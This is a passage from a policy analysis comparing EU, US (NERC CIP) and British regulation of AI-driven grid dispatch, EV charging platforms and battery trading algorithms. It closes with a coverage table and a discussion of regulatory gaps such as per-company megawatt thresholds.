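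Article 5a applies to the charging platform's power purchases, not to its chargers. Suppose the platform's algorithm buys 350 MWh for the cheapest hour of the night. If the price is correct, the order is within the company's limits and the market works normally, the company has complied, even if the cars then all start charging in the same second rather than over ten minutes. A platform that only optimises charging on a retail tariff, while another company buys the power, would not be trading.

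The grid operator's dispatch model is outside Article 5a too, because it selects other companies' offers instead of submitting its own.

REMIT separately prohibits market manipulation, including keeping a price at an artificial level. It is unclear whether a bidding algorithm breaks this rule if it learns to avoid price cuts without any agreement between the companies. The regulator's right to ask for details of strategies and tests could at least help it investigate.

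### NERC's 15-minute test

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, cover the computers used to operate the bulk electric system. That system is roughly the power lines of 100 kilovolts and above and the larger power stations connected to them.

A computer falls under NERC's main test if its failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the reliable operation of the bulk electric system depends on. Having backup equipment does not exempt the computer, so an operator cannot exclude a dispatch model simply because a conventional solver could take over. The Commission's draft does almost the opposite, excluding a demand forecast because other systems handle the core safety functions.

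A real-time dispatch model easily meets the test, since it produces about three schedules in 15 minutes. A day-ahead forecast usually doesn't, because if a manipulated forecast leads the operator to start too few generators, the shortage may come 20 hours later. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the manipulated temperatures caused damage through this kind of forecast. Similar software, and perhaps the same weather feed, could therefore fall under the CIP standards in one use but not in another.

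The required level of security depends on size. For organisations that balance supply and demand, a control centre responsible for at least 3,000 MW of generation is "high impact", and one responsible for at least 1,500 MW is "medium impact". A control centre from which a company remotely operates 1,500 MW of power stations is also medium impact. Smaller systems are usually "low impact" and have far fewer requirements.

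The charging platform could cause trouble within seconds, so it would meet the 15-minute test, but it falls outside NERC's standards for other reasons. Home chargers connect to local distribution networks, which US law excludes from NERC's authority. NERC also registers companies for particular roles on the bulk system, such as operating power stations or transmission lines, and an aggregator that owns neither normally has no such role. Even if NERC counted the chargers as a power station, their 1,400 MW would be just below the medium-impact threshold.

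The standards recognise that switching off load can be dangerous. A utility system is rated medium impact if it automatically disconnects at least 300 MW in an emergency as part of a required load-shedding programme. The charging platform can switch off 350 MW on an ordinary evening, but it isn't part of such a programme, so this rule doesn't cover it. A grid operator can set security conditions in its contracts with aggregators, but those conditions may differ between markets.

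CIP compliance is also weak evidence that an AI makes good decisions. The standards cover access, software changes, suppliers and recovery from incidents. An operator could meet all the requirements and still run a model that overloads a line at an unusual level of demand. Other NERC standards cover the results of dispatch. One, for instance, limits the area control error and prohibits an operator from staying outside that limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. This applies whether a person, a conventional solver or a neural network calculated the dispatch. It gives operators a good reason to test their AI, but it does not specify how to do so.

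In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. Operators can use it as guidance, but NERC can enforce only its reliability standards, which US regulators have to approve first.

### Britain's 300 MW threshold

Britain plans to regulate companies like the charging platform for the load they control. The UK government's factsheet *Large load controllers*, updated in March 2026, confirms the threshold of 300 MW. A company that controls at least that much through energy smart appliances, such as car chargers and home batteries, would count as a provider of an essential service. It would fall under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already cover other important energy companies.

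The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025, was not yet law at the end of November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and on 28 November it still described the Bill as passing through Parliament. Royal Assent alone would not bring every duty into force, because the government has to settle many details after the Bill passes.

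Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a large load controller would have to tell regulators about a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the maximum fine for serious breaches as £17 million or 4 per cent of global turnover. The energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator, would jointly supervise load controllers, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*.

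The UK government is already working out how to inspect load controllers. In June 2026 it opened a consultation, *Large Load Controllers* (2026), on a version of the Cyber Assessment Framework for these companies. The framework is a method for judging how well an organisation meets its security duties. The energy department, DESNZ, says that nobody had regulated load controllers for cybersecurity before, and that they generally rely more on ordinary IT and have more connections to other systems than traditional energy companies do. These same traits make a charging platform hard to place in the Purdue model.

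At 7 kW per charger, 300 MW is about 43,000 chargers. The platform with 200,000 chargers would control 1,400 MW, more than four times the threshold. If five companies had 40,000 chargers each, every company would be below the threshold at 280 MW, but together they could still switch 1,400 MW.

Whether a rule applies can also depend on how the regulator counts the load. A company with 100,000 chargers could control 700 MW if all of them were in use, but only about 175 MW on an evening when a quarter are. The higher figure is more useful for security because an intruder can also start idle chargers.

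The new load-controller category also depends on the type of equipment. A company that remotely controls three 100 MW hydrogen plants could cause as large a change as 43,000 chargers, but an industrial plant is not obviously an energy smart appliance. The category by itself probably would not cover the plants or their owners, though other rules might.

The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require home and workplace chargers sold in Great Britain to have a random delay of up to ten minutes by default. The rule applies regardless of how many chargers an operator controls. The delay directly limits the danger by spreading out a jump in demand, whether an attacker or a cheap tariff caused it. It is not a complete defence, because drivers can override it.

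Ofgem has published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It encourages companies to manage AI risks and make people responsible for them, but it does not create new legal duties. Article 5a of the EU's REMIT does not apply in Great Britain because the EU adopted it after Brexit, but Britain's own version of REMIT still prohibits market manipulation.

### Coverage and gaps

The table shows how far each regime reaches.

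| Regime | Grid operator's dispatch model | Charging platform | Battery trading algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Possibly, if its failure endangers people and the operator is a critical entity | Possibly, under the same conditions; less likely with limits in the chargers | Unlikely |
| EU network code on cybersecurity | Yes, once an authority has identified the operator | Only if an authority identifies the company | Only if an authority identifies the company |
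| REMIT Article 5a | No | Only for automatic wholesale trading | Yes |
| NERC's CIP standards | Yes for real-time dispatch, usually no for day-ahead forecasts | Usually no | Usually no, unless it also controls large batteries on the bulk system |
| Britain's 2018 network security rules | Yes | Not as a load controller | Not for trading alone |
| British Bill, still in Parliament on 28 November 2026 | Yes | Yes, from 300 MW | Not for trading alone |
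| Ofgem's AI guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Existing rules cover the dispatch model best because grid operators were heavily regulated before they used AI. The charging platform can change demand faster than a five-minute dispatch run, but its legal duties depend on the country, how many chargers it has and whether an authority has designated it. In the United States, it can fall largely outside mandatory grid security standards because it owns no part of the bulk power system.

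The rules also leave a gap for mistakes that involve no attacker. Cybersecurity rules mainly cover intruders, and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to safety components. A pricing model that the Commission considers too indirect to count as a safety component could therefore make thousands of chargers start together without breaking either set of rules. If the model trades automatically, Article 5a requires limits on its orders, but those limits do not control how fast the chargers respond.

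The megawatt thresholds also apply to each company separately, so they miss the risk of one cause affecting several companies. If the five British companies with 280 MW each bought the same price forecast, one error could move all 1,400 MW, yet none of them would be large enough to count as a load controller. The forecasting company would not meet the threshold either, because it would control no load. The Bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, but according to Mondaq, these must supply an organisation the rules already regulate, such as a provider of an essential service. Selling forecasts to the five companies would not be enough, because they are too small to be regulated as load controllers.
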